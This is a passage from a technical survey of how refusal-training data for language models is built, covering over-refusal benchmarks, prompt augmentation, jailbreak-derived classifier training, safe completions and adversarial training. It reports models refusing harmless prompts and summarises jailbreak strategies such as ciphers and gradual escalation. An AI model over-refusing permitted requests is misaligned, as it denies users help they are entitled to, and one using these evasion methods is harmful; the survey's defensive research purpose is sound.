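A harmful share of 1.8 percent is low for the whole collection, but it amounts to more than 1,400 prompts. The hard subset contains only about 1,000 prompts, selected because strong models refused them. Such models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so the harmful share of the hard subset could be well above 1.8 percent. A developer who trains on this subset should recheck the labels, because each harmful prompt mislabelled as harmless teaches the model to comply with harmful requests.

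Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Newer rewriting methods start from harmless prompts, which makes labelling errors less likely. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaces one or two words of an ordinary instruction with violent or criminal-sounding wording, such as an idiom or jargon. Claude Opus 5.5 then checks that the request hasn't changed, that both versions are harmless and that the new one is more alarming. But the median refusal rate on these prompts was only 4 percent across the models tested, so a developer would have to generate many of them to find a few that a model wrongly refuses.

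### PHTest: searching for false refusals

A program can search directly for harmless prompts that a given model refuses. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, built prompts one token at a time, choosing tokens that raise

log p(prompt | context) + β log p(refusal | prompt).

The first term favours text a user might plausibly write. The context can be a short instruction or an example of a real request, which lets the developer steer the topic. The second term favours prompts that the model is likely to answer with a standard refusal.

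Nothing in this formula requires the prompt to be harmless, so the choice of the weight β matters. If β is too small, the model answers the prompts, and if it is too large, the search finds prompts that are actually harmful. Intermediate values find prompts that the model refuses with less certainty, most of which are harmless. On XSTest, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a higher refusal likelihood than a randomly chosen harmless one 79 percent of the time, so refusal likelihood is useful for guiding the search but too unreliable to be the final check that a prompt is harmless.

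The researchers therefore had GPT-4 remove incoherent prompts and labelled the rest by hand. Their dataset, PHTest, has 2,069 harmless prompts and 1,191 that they call controversial. Some of the prompts caused refusals without containing any alarming words, so lists of dangerous-sounding words would miss these failures.

### EvoRefuse: evolving prompts that a model refuses

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, wanted a search that would cover more varied wording. Their aim is to find the harmless prompt x with the highest refusal probability. This probability is a sum over every answer y the model could give:

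p(refusal | x) = Σ p(y | x) p(refusal | x, y).

Estimating very small refusal probabilities by sampling is unreliable, so the researchers use a lower bound. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, which gives

log p(refusal | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x) + log p(refusal | x, y)] + H.

Here E is an average over sampled answers and H is their entropy, a measure of how varied they are. The first term inside the brackets measures how confident the model is in its answer, and the second measures how clearly the answer is a refusal. The researchers treat H as a constant and drop it. They estimate the rest from K sampled answers:

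F(x) = (1/K) Σ [log p(refusal | yₖ) + (λ/Tₖ) log p(yₖ | x)].

A small classifier supplies the refusal term. Tₖ is the length of answer k in tokens, and λ sets the weight on confidence.

If the answers are sampled directly from the model, H and the average confidence cancel exactly, leaving only the refusal term. Dropping H while keeping confidence makes the score favour prompts that draw confident, predictable refusals over prompts that the model refuses just as often but in more varied words. The favoured prompts may well be good training examples, but a higher score doesn't always mean a higher refusal probability, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

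The search starts from a seed prompt and repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the current prompt in several ways, such as adding a suspicious context, alarming words or extreme emotion. It also explains why each version is harmless.
2. GPT-4o, acting as judge, reads these explanations and discards any version it considers harmful.
3. The program scores the remaining versions. GPT-4o combines pairs of the best ones into new prompts, which go through the same safety check.
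4. The program picks the candidate with the highest score. If this beats the current prompt's score, the candidate replaces it. If the score is lower by d, the candidate still replaces it with probability e^(−d/τ).
5. The program lowers τ and starts again.

Accepting a worse prompt now and then keeps the search from getting stuck on one idea. A candidate that scores 0.5 lower has a 61 percent chance of acceptance when τ is 1, but less than 1 percent when τ is 0.1. At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring prompt it has kept.

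One resulting prompt asks for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode" with flavour. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that guided the search, refused it but answered when the researchers replaced those words with "bold" and "burst". The model refused 65 percent of the 582 test prompts made this way and at most 14 percent of the prompts in any earlier collection. Three annotators judged about 93 percent of the new prompts harmless, 5 percent debatable and 2 percent harmful, so mislabelled prompts can explain only a small part of the difference.

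Wu and colleagues also made 3,000 training prompts and had GPT-4o write a helpful answer and a refusal for each. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts, alone or combined with one collection of harmless look-alikes. A GPT model classified the responses, and the table shows the refusal rates in percent.

| Training data | HarmBench (harmful) | JailbreakV (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | EvoRefuse test (harmless) |
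|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95 | 60 | 10 | 66 |
| Harmful prompts only | 100 | 81 | 55 | 98 |
| With OR-Bench | 98 | 70 | 10 | 44 |
| With PHTest | 98 | 73 | 10 | 41 |
| With EvoRefuse, supervised | 96 | 74 | 7 | 25 |
| With EvoRefuse, preference training | 95 | 67 | 5 | 23 |

Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts. All three collections reversed this, but they also lowered the refusal rate on jailbreaks from 81 percent to between 67 and 74 percent, which was still above the model's original rate.

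The choice of collection mattered much less than using one at all. Wu and colleagues report about 30 percent fewer over-refusals with supervised training on EvoRefuse than with the next-best collection. On XSTest, however, EvoRefuse's lead over OR-Bench and PHTest is only 3 percentage points, or seven or eight prompts. The lead is much larger on the EvoRefuse test, but those prompts come from the same search as the training data.

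### FalseReject: several models and a cautious answer

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of writing prompts among several models. One model extracts the people, places, objects and ideas from existing harmful prompts, along with the relationships between them. A generator uses these to write a prompt that sounds harmful but isn't. A discriminator judges whether the prompt is harmless, and its comments guide the next attempt.

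Other models then try to answer the prompt. If none refuses, the generator tries again. If at least one refuses, a final model decides whether the prompt is harmless and counts as a real case of over-refusal. The process produced 15,000 training prompts in 44 categories. People checked the separate test set of 1,100 prompts.

FalseReject fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general instructions, with and without 1,300 of its own examples. Adding the examples raised the model's share of acceptable answers from 57 to 99 percent on the FalseReject test and from 45 to 65 percent on OR-Bench's hard subset, and slightly improved its results on harmful prompts. The smaller gain on OR-Bench suggests that part of the gain on the FalseReject test came from learning the style of that dataset's prompts.

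The scoring may also overstate these results. The target answers discuss a harmless and a harmful reading of the prompt, help with the harmless one and warn about the other. The researchers count a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that answered every prompt this way would get a perfect score, even if it gave unnecessary warnings to users with plainly innocent questions.

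### A boundary inside one topic

The datasets so far cover many kinds of harm, whereas López-Ávila and colleagues focused on politics. They tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulation or propaganda but still explain the same events and institutions. Training on refusals alone raised the share of manipulative prompts that the model refused from 9.47 to 84.75 percent, but it also left the model refusing 74 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts.

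That run used refusals Qwen had written itself, including those from the repeated attempts that cut the share of prompts without a refusal from 19.88 to 0.20 percent. The researchers also tried pairing each failed prompt with a neutral refusal taken from another prompt. They don't claim either repair produced a better final model, so it is unclear how much the lost prompts matter.

The source of the harmless answers had a large effect. The researchers first added about 5,000 harmless examples with answers from a public dataset. They then replaced those answers with ones written by Qwen, using an automatic judge to confirm that they weren't refusals. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2 to 5.2 percent in one pair of runs and from 25.2 to 4.4 percent in another, while harmful answers increased modestly.

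One explanation is that a model's own answers disturb its existing behaviour less. But the replacement changed both who wrote the answers and whether anyone checked them. In a separate comparison where Qwen wrote all the answers, checking them made no clear difference, which suggests that who wrote them mattered more. The prompts in the compared sets also didn't match perfectly.

Next, the researchers added the harmless halves of boundary pairs. They tested the result on 1,539 held-out pairs, using a different run from the one with 74 percent over-refusal:

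| Held-out prompts | Refused without harmless halves in training | Refused with them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless halves | 32.94% (507 prompts) | 4.16% (64 prompts) |
| Harmful halves | 91.88% (1,414 prompts) | 87.72% (1,350 prompts) |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. If users sent both kinds equally often, the change would be worthwhile as long as a missed refusal was less than about seven times as bad as a wrong one. Harmless political questions are probably much more common than requests for propaganda, which strengthens the case for the change. A developer might still reject such a change for a topic like weapons.

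The improvement evidently didn't extend from politics, the topic of the boundary pairs, to unrelated harmless requests such as how to gut a fish. When the researchers added harmless halves to a different training mixture, Qwen's wrong refusals on the held-out pairs fell from 53.0 to 4.6 percent, but its refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2 percent. For a second model, based on DeepSeek-R1, wrong refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0 to 28.7 percent, while those on XSTest rose slightly, from 18.0 to 19.2 percent.

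To reduce over-refusal, the researchers generated 11,955 harmless prompts containing alarming words, many modelled on XSTest's prompt types. Examples include "shoot" in a competitive game and "morphine" in a chemistry class. Adding these prompts to the training data lowered over-refusal on XSTest, even in mixtures that already contained the harmless halves.

All of this evidence comes from one topic, and mostly from one 8-billion-parameter model. The held-out pairs came from an earlier version of the program that wrote the training pairs, and the researchers didn't fully check for near-duplicates. When they repeated three training recipes with a different random seed, wrong refusals on the pairs changed by up to 6.5 points. That is far less than the 29-point drop in the main test, but it makes small differences between recipes hard to interpret.

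Some of the generated prompts also have faults that an automatic check for refusals can't catch. The harmless prompt in one pair asks about the effects of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan. There was no such coup, so a good answer would correct the question.

### Who decides which half is harmful

Whether a borderline prompt counts as harmless depends on the labeler's rules. Cui and colleagues count it as over-refusal if a model declines to tell a shop owner about popular shoplifting methods to watch for. A shoplifter could send the same prompt. Labeling it harmless means judging that the answer helps shopkeepers more than it helps thieves, and another developer could reasonably disagree.

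An and colleagues separate the controversial prompts in PHTest from the clearly harmless ones. They treat refusing a harmless prompt as a fault and refusing a controversial one as a matter of developer preference. Between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet, refusals fell from 70 to 34 percent on harmless prompts but only from 87 to 62 percent on controversial ones, a difference that a single over-refusal rate would have hidden.

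López-Ávila and colleagues go further and let each deployment decide which prompts count as harmful. They call the boundary in their data "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". One of their harmful prompts asks the model to argue that Australia's border force acted maliciously in enforcing a refugee policy. A government information service might want its assistant to refuse this prompt, but an assistant that refused it would be of little use to newspaper columnists. Because the developer writes the rule before generating the pairs, the same method could train both assistants, with this prompt's label reversed for the columnists' assistant.

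This answers the objection when a developer knows the deployment and can train a separate version of the model for it. A general assistant serves both columnists and civil servants, so its developer still has to choose a default and defend it. López-Ávila and colleagues ask that such policies be transparent and accountable, since refusing too little can enable manipulation and refusing too much can keep people from legitimate political information.

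Disagreement over labels also makes it risky to combine public datasets. If one dataset labels the shopkeeper's question harmless and another labels it harmful, training on both teaches the model both to answer it and to refuse it. In the simplified model, equal numbers of the two labels would leave the refusal probability at one half, so the shopkeeper would sometimes get an answer and sometimes a refusal. Developers can avoid this by relabelling disputed prompts under one set of rules before merging the data.

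## Rewriting and selecting prompts, and writing the target answers

After labelling their prompts, developers often rewrite them to produce more, or keep only a well-chosen subset. For supervised training, they also have to write an answer to each prompt. All three steps affect how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

### Rewrites that keep the label, and rewrites that change it

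A model that learns to refuse one form of a request may still comply with another. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained one version of Meta's LLaMA 7B to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and another to refuse the same requests worded as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. The version trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the version trained on instructions. Training on an even mixture of the two avoided most of this problem.

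Developers therefore write variants of each prompt, a practice called augmentation. They may translate it, paraphrase it, lengthen or shorten it, change its tense, or put it in the mouth of a different person. The variant normally inherits the original's label, which may no longer be right. Take the bakery owner who asks for a fake five-star review:

| What changes | Rewritten prompt | Still harmful? |
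|---|---|---|
| Language | The same request in French | Yes |
| Wording | "I run a bakery. Give me a rave review in the voice of a regular who adores our sourdough." | Yes |
| Length | "Write a five-star review from a customer who loved the sourdough." | Unclear, because the customer may be the one asking |
| Persona | "I bought bread at a bakery this morning. Write a five-star review saying I loved the sourdough." | No |
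| Form | "Why do some bakeries write five-star reviews of their own bread?" | No |

Translating or paraphrasing a prompt is safe as long as the new version preserves who is asking, for what purpose, and what the answer would contain. In one case, shortening a prompt removed the only fact that made the request dishonest.

A rewrite can also make a harmless prompt harmful. Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI rules under which a model may give general information about a sensitive subject but should refuse if the user states an intention to do harm. Adding one sentence about a harmful plan therefore reverses the prompt's label, even if the question stays the same.

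Automatic rewriting makes such shifts easy to miss. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn questions into instructions, and one of the examples they gave the model turned a question about how to kill people into a request for a poem on the subject. The rewritten prompt would have the wrong label for a developer whose rules allow dark poetry.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues checked their rewritten test prompts by comparing answers. A version of Claude without refusal training answered both the original and the rewrite, and they dropped the rewrite if the two answers had too little in common. The same check would work on training prompts. It would catch the question about why bakeries fake reviews, but not the change of persona, because the review is much the same whoever asks for it.

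The problem also affects prompts from human attackers. Some of those who attacked Anthropic's system reworded questions until they were barely harmful, for instance by asking about a protein instead of a named toxin. When the researchers gave a sample of the attackers' prompts to a model with no refusal training, only about 16 percent produced a sufficiently harmful answer. The researchers attribute this to attackers having changed the meaning of the questions. Labelling every such prompt harmful would teach a model to refuse ordinary biochemistry questions.

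### Many variants from one observed attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used rewriting to react quickly to new attacks on a model already in use. They chose six jailbreak strategies, such as escalating gradually over several turns or writing the request in a cipher. For each strategy, they showed a language model one successful attack and had it summarise the strategy, then apply it to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy. Since each variant starts from a known harmful request, it is less likely to be mislabelled than a free paraphrase.

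The researchers then trained Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screens prompts before the chat model sees them. The average attack success rate was about 12 percent with no new variants and about 1.3 percent with 1,000 attempts per strategy. When there were no new variants, they repeated the observed attacks until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from variety, not the amount of text.

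With one observed example per strategy, training on the variants cut the success rate of further attacks of the same form by 99.6 percent, and that of altered forms, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by 93.6 percent. The altered forms still closely resemble the attacks in training, so the result is little evidence of protection against an entirely new strategy. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the increase would probably be larger on prompts from other sources, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of chats.

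### Examples generated from written rules

Peng and colleagues trained a filter rather than the chat model. Sharma and colleagues also chose filters, partly because in their early attempts, fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for example from text to code.

Their training data starts from two lists of written rules, which they call a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring restricted chemicals and turning them into weapons. The harmless list covers subjects such as school chemistry, cleaning products and how fireworks work. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this particular filter should block only chemical weapons. The process then runs as follows:

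1. A model without refusal training writes prompts that cover the rules.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
4. The developers translate and paraphrase the examples and disguise them with jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
5. They add ordinary harmless prompts and answers, then train one filter to read prompts and another to read answers.

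The second filter estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Adding the examples generated from the harmless list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40 percent, even though the training set already contained a pool of ordinary harmless examples. These examples help catch attacks because developers set a filter's threshold so that it blocks only a small share of harmless prompts. If the filter gives prompts about school chemistry a high score, developers have to raise the threshold to let them through, and more attacks then score below it.

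However, harmless examples can be too similar to what the rules prohibit. Sharma and colleagues left out data from automated red-teaming when they trained the chemical weapons filters, because its supposedly harmless prompts resembled the prohibited categories so closely that they made the labels noisy. Boundary pairs avoid this problem only if the rules make clear which prompt in each pair is harmful.

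A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), trains linear probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input) on graded labels from a larger classifier instead of yes-or-no labels. A graded label can at least show that an example is doubtful.

In automated tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 percent of jailbreaks about chemical weapons on its own and 95 percent with the filters. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7 percent. The filters made mistakes more often on chemistry questions, wrongly blocking 1.5 percent of those in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

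People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier version, and nobody found a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. But that version refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic. The usable filters were not tested against the same attackers, so the resistance to human attack and the low refusal rate were measured on different systems.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* sets a much stricter limit on over-refusal, at 0.1 percent of chats in a public collection. It reports that combining probes with separate classifiers catches more attacks with less compute, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

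None of this changes the chat model's own refusals. A developer could reuse the generated prompts and labels for refusal training, but supervised training of a chat model requires a good answer to each prompt, not just the label that a filter needs.

### How many examples are enough

Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. Harmful answers began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000 examples (roughly 2 to 5 percent of the mixture) were enough to reduce them substantially. With 2,000, the model responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest.

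The set contained no harmless prompts written to look harmful, which later datasets include to prevent over-refusal. This result therefore does not establish a general limit on how much safety data to use.

### Less is Safer: choosing 2,400 examples

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tried to get more from a set of about that size. Their dataset, Less is Safer, has 1,200 harmless prompts that look harmful and 1,200 harmful prompts chosen from TRIDENT-Edge, a public collection of about 19,000.

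To choose the harmful half, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that translates a model's internal vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as biological weapons or copyright. If a share p of safety prompts and a share q of general instructions activate a feature, its score is essentially

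log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)].

A feature that appears in 2 percent of safety prompts and 0.1 percent of general ones scores about 3.0. A feature that appears in 60 percent of safety prompts and 50 percent of general ones scores only 0.4, although the gap in percentage points is larger. The score therefore highlights features that are rare overall but much more common in safety prompts than in general ones.

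The method makes little use of this property because it treats every feature with a positive score as safety-related. The score is positive whenever p is greater than q, so the logarithms affect only how ties are broken. A feature for roles in academia counts as much as one for biological weapons if safety prompts activate it slightly more often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such features were included.

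The program then builds the set one prompt at a time, always taking the prompt with the highest value of

(safety features not yet covered) / (number of words).

The score divides the number of features a prompt adds by its length in words, so a 20-word prompt that adds 10 features scores 0.5, while a 200-word prompt that adds 40 scores 0.2. Without the division, the program tends to select long prompts, many of them jailbreaks. In an experiment with 1,200 prompts from a sister collection, TRIDENT-Core, removing the division raised the rate of harmful answers to the plain requests in one test from 0.6 to 5.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for random selection.

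The harmless half comes from a loop of models much like FalseReject's. A generator rewrites harmless prompts from OR-Bench until a safety classifier, the guard, flags them but a judge model still rates them harmless. Another model then writes the cautious partial answers.

A professional reviewer found 91 percent of a sample of 200 suitable. The rest were either harmful or not alarming at all.

The researchers trained a Llama and a Qwen model on this set and on several larger ones. The table gives averages, in percent, over six tests of harmful prompts and five of harmless ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts handled safely and the share of harmless prompts answered.

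| Training set | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: F1 | Qwen: harmful answers | Qwen: harmless refused | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer (2,400) | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 87.1 |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 10.8 | 28.5 | 79.4 | 10.1 | 28.5 | 79.7 |
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.0 | 49.2 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 40.3 | 74.0 |

Less is Safer has the best F1 on both models, and training on it took about one GPU-hour, compared with 289 for WildJailbreak's own training recipe. But TRIDENT-Edge was at least as safe on all six harmful tests for both models. On three of those tests, Qwen also gave more harmful answers after training on Less is Safer than after training on WildJailbreak. One of the three was the set of plain harmful requests in S-Eval, where Qwen's rate of harmful answers was 16.3 percent with Less is Safer, 12.6 percent with WildJailbreak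 and 2.5 percent with TRIDENT-Edge.

Less is Safer's lead over WildJailbreak on Llama also depends on a single test of harmless prompts, FalseReject. The refusal rate on that test was 10.5 percent with Less is Safer and 48.7 percent with WildJailbreak, but Less is Safer's own harmless prompts come from a process similar to FalseReject's. If FalseReject is left out of the averages, WildJailbreak leads on Llama, with an F1 of 82.4 to 79.5, while Less is Safer still leads on Qwen, by 86.1 to 83.8. On XSTest, whose prompts people wrote by hand, the Llama model refused 34.8 percent after training on Less is Safer and 6.4 percent after training on WildJailbreak.

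Li and colleagues' figures suggest that the harmless half of their data contributed more to the result than their feature-guided selection, which they credit with much of it. When they trained Llama on 2,400 harmful prompts selected by features, it gave harmful answers 2.1 percent of the time and refused 56.5 percent of harmless prompts. With 2,400 random prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, the figures were 2.3 and 52.1 percent. At that size, the selection made no clear difference to safety and did not reduce over-refusal.

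### Spreading the choice across internal vectors

Selection may matter more when the set is very small. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (*Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, 2026) collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the internal vector that the open model Mistral 7B computed for each. Prompts from different families of attack often had similar vectors, so a set that looks varied to a reader may be repetitive for the model.

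The researchers compressed the vectors to 25 numbers each and chose prompts by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the prompt whose nearest neighbour among those already chosen is farthest away. They compared this with random selection by training Mistral on 50 to 100 jailbreaks alongside a fixed set of harmless instructions. The table shows how many of about 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts the trained model explicitly refused.

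| Jailbreaks in training | Spread-out selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 |

The spread-out selection produced more refusals than random selection at every size, and again on a second test, but the difference was never more than 37. Increasing the number of random prompts from 50 to 60 added 251 refusals. A developer who can add a few more examples would therefore gain more by doing so than by choosing the first 50 carefully. The comparison counted only refusals of harmful prompts, so a gain could partly reflect a model that refuses more of everything.

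### The wording of a refusal

Kim and Kim greatly reduced over-refusal by deleting the stock opening from refusals and keeping the reason. They also tried several other ways of writing the same answers, which came from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent.

| Target answer for harmful training prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful test prompts answered |
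|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44 | 4 |
| One of 15 different refusals, then a reason | 55 | 2 |
| A reason, with the refusal at the end | 60 | 4 |
| A reason only | 71 | 6 |
| A reason that names the requested act | 80 | 5 |

The second row is the most informative because "Thank you for asking!" refuses nothing, yet it caused almost as much over-refusal as the stock apology. The over-refusal seems to come from a fixed opening that appears only in answers to harmful prompts. A model can learn to produce that opening whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, and then continue with the rest of the refusal. To give a reason that names the act, such as counterfeiting money, the model has to take account of what the prompt asks for.

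Kim and Kim tested the link with individual words on five examples: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. They trained five models on the same harmful prompts, one for each word, and added the stock refusal only to answers whose prompt contained that word. They asked the models 50 harmless questions about each word. The model with refusals tied to "shoot" answered 72 percent of the harmless "shoot" questions, while the others answered 88 to 90 percent. The effect was weaker for some words. The share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60 to 36 percent when the refusals were tied to "money", but it also fell to 42 percent when they were tied to any of the other words.

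Removing the refusal raised the rate of harmful answers from 2 to 6 percent on the test in the table, and from 0 to 6 percent for Mistral 7B. Average results on four jailbreak tests barely changed. A developer who wants users to see a plain refusal could put it at the end of the answer, which recovers much of the benefit.

### Safe completions for dual-use prompts

So far, each prompt has been one to refuse or one to answer. This works better for requests for fake reviews than for dual-use questions, which could come from a student or an attacker. A general answer to a dual-use question is harmless, but a detailed one is not. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, bases the decision on the answer instead of the prompt. Under OpenAI's earlier rules, the model had to refuse anything too close to advice on wrongdoing. The newer rules depend on whether the answer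 would materially lower the barrier to harm. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but no working instructions.

The supervised examples therefore contain three kinds of answer: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward described earlier, safety multiplied by helpfulness. With invented scores for a dual-use question, it works like this:

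| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General overview | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Overview with a few risky details | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The first three rows show why the model learns to give overviews. The last row shows a weakness, which is that a minor violation loses only part of the safety score, so the helpfulness gained from a little risky detail can outweigh the loss. Developers can prevent this by making the safety score drop steeply at the first violation, but then the score no longer distinguishes small mistakes from serious ones.

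Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in whether they had learned to refuse or to give safe completions. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and anything with safety advice a higher one.

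Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules reached similar conclusions about prompts on illegal activity. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30 percent of the time.

The remaining failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, graders judged 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, which learned to give safe completions. These two models differ in many other ways, but the results for the controlled pair shifted in the same direction.

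Safe completions also make disputed prompts usable as training data. A model can tell the shop owner which shoplifting methods to watch for without anyone deciding whether the person asking is a thief. Someone still has to set a limit on how much detail is acceptable, and the judge has to recognise when any sampled answer exceeds it.

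## From image perturbations to searches over words

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, where an algorithm can calculate the hard examples. The same approach would let developers of chat models generate examples without contractors or attacker models, but the calculation depends on properties of images that text mostly lacks. The most direct attempt to apply it to refusals worked mainly against one kind of attack.

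### How small changes add up to a wrong answer

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose one has 1,000 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1 and weights of either 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" when the score is above zero. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.03, brightening those with negative weights and darkening those with positive ones. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but all 1,000 push in the same direction:

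1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3.

A picture that scored 0.2 now scores −0.1, so the classifier no longer labels it a cat, although a person would barely see a difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work on them. Their attack starts from the gradient of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with respect to the image. This gradient lists how much the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

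attacked image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL).

The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves handwritten digits readable to people, a network misread 89.4 percent of the attacked digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that real networks are less linear in the direction of this attack than in random directions, so the linear example can't fully explain why the attack works.

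Goodfellow and colleagues then gave ordinary and attacked digits equal weight in training, and the error rate on attacked digits fell to 17.9 percent. When they trained on random pixel noise of the same size instead, the error rate stayed between 86 and 91 percent. Almost all of the benefit came from choosing the changes that most increased the model's errors, which is the basic argument for training on adversarial examples rather than varied ones.

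### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ is the network's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is a change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as moving each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The inner problem is to find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to choose parameters that minimize the average (E) of this worst-case loss over images. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it.

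The guarantee holds only if the algorithm really finds the worst change. A single gradient step often doesn't, because the gradient changes as the image does. Mądry and colleagues therefore use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL)].

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. If a pixel starts at brightness 100 and can change by at most 8, four upward steps of 2 bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection moves it back to 108.

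Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Start each one at a random point within its allowed range and run the attack against the current network.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Move on to the next batch and calculate new attacks.

To check whether the attack comes close to the worst case, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were similar. This suggests that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find a much worse change, though a rare one could still exist.

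The trained digit classifier got 98.8 percent of ordinary images right and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the network got 87.3 percent of ordinary images right, down from 95.2 percent with ordinary training, and 45.8 percent under attack.

Two of the failures resemble failures of refusal training. When the researchers allowed large changes but trained on single-step attacks, the network learned to recognise that narrow set of attacks and had no resistance to multi-step attacks. When they trained a network that was too small, it gave the same answer for every image, much as a chat model can end up refusing everything. Separating classes of images together with all their allowed variants takes a more complicated boundary than separating the original images alone, and a small network can't represent it.

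### Four assumptions that text breaks

The image method relies on continuous inputs, a small region in which the label can't change, cheap gradients and a single correct label.

**Continuous inputs.** A pixel can move from 100 to 102, but a token can't move a fiftieth of the way from "review" to "reply".

Changing each pixel's brightness by a few levels doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so an attacked image can keep its original label without anyone looking at it. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the training procedure as copying labels from nearby points. This works only while the limit on pixel changes is small. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey.

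No simple limit on the size of a change works for text. Adding "a reply to" made the request for a fake bakery review harmless, while translating the original request into French changed nearly every word and left it harmful. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore include prompts whose correct label has changed and exclude most of the disguises attackers use.

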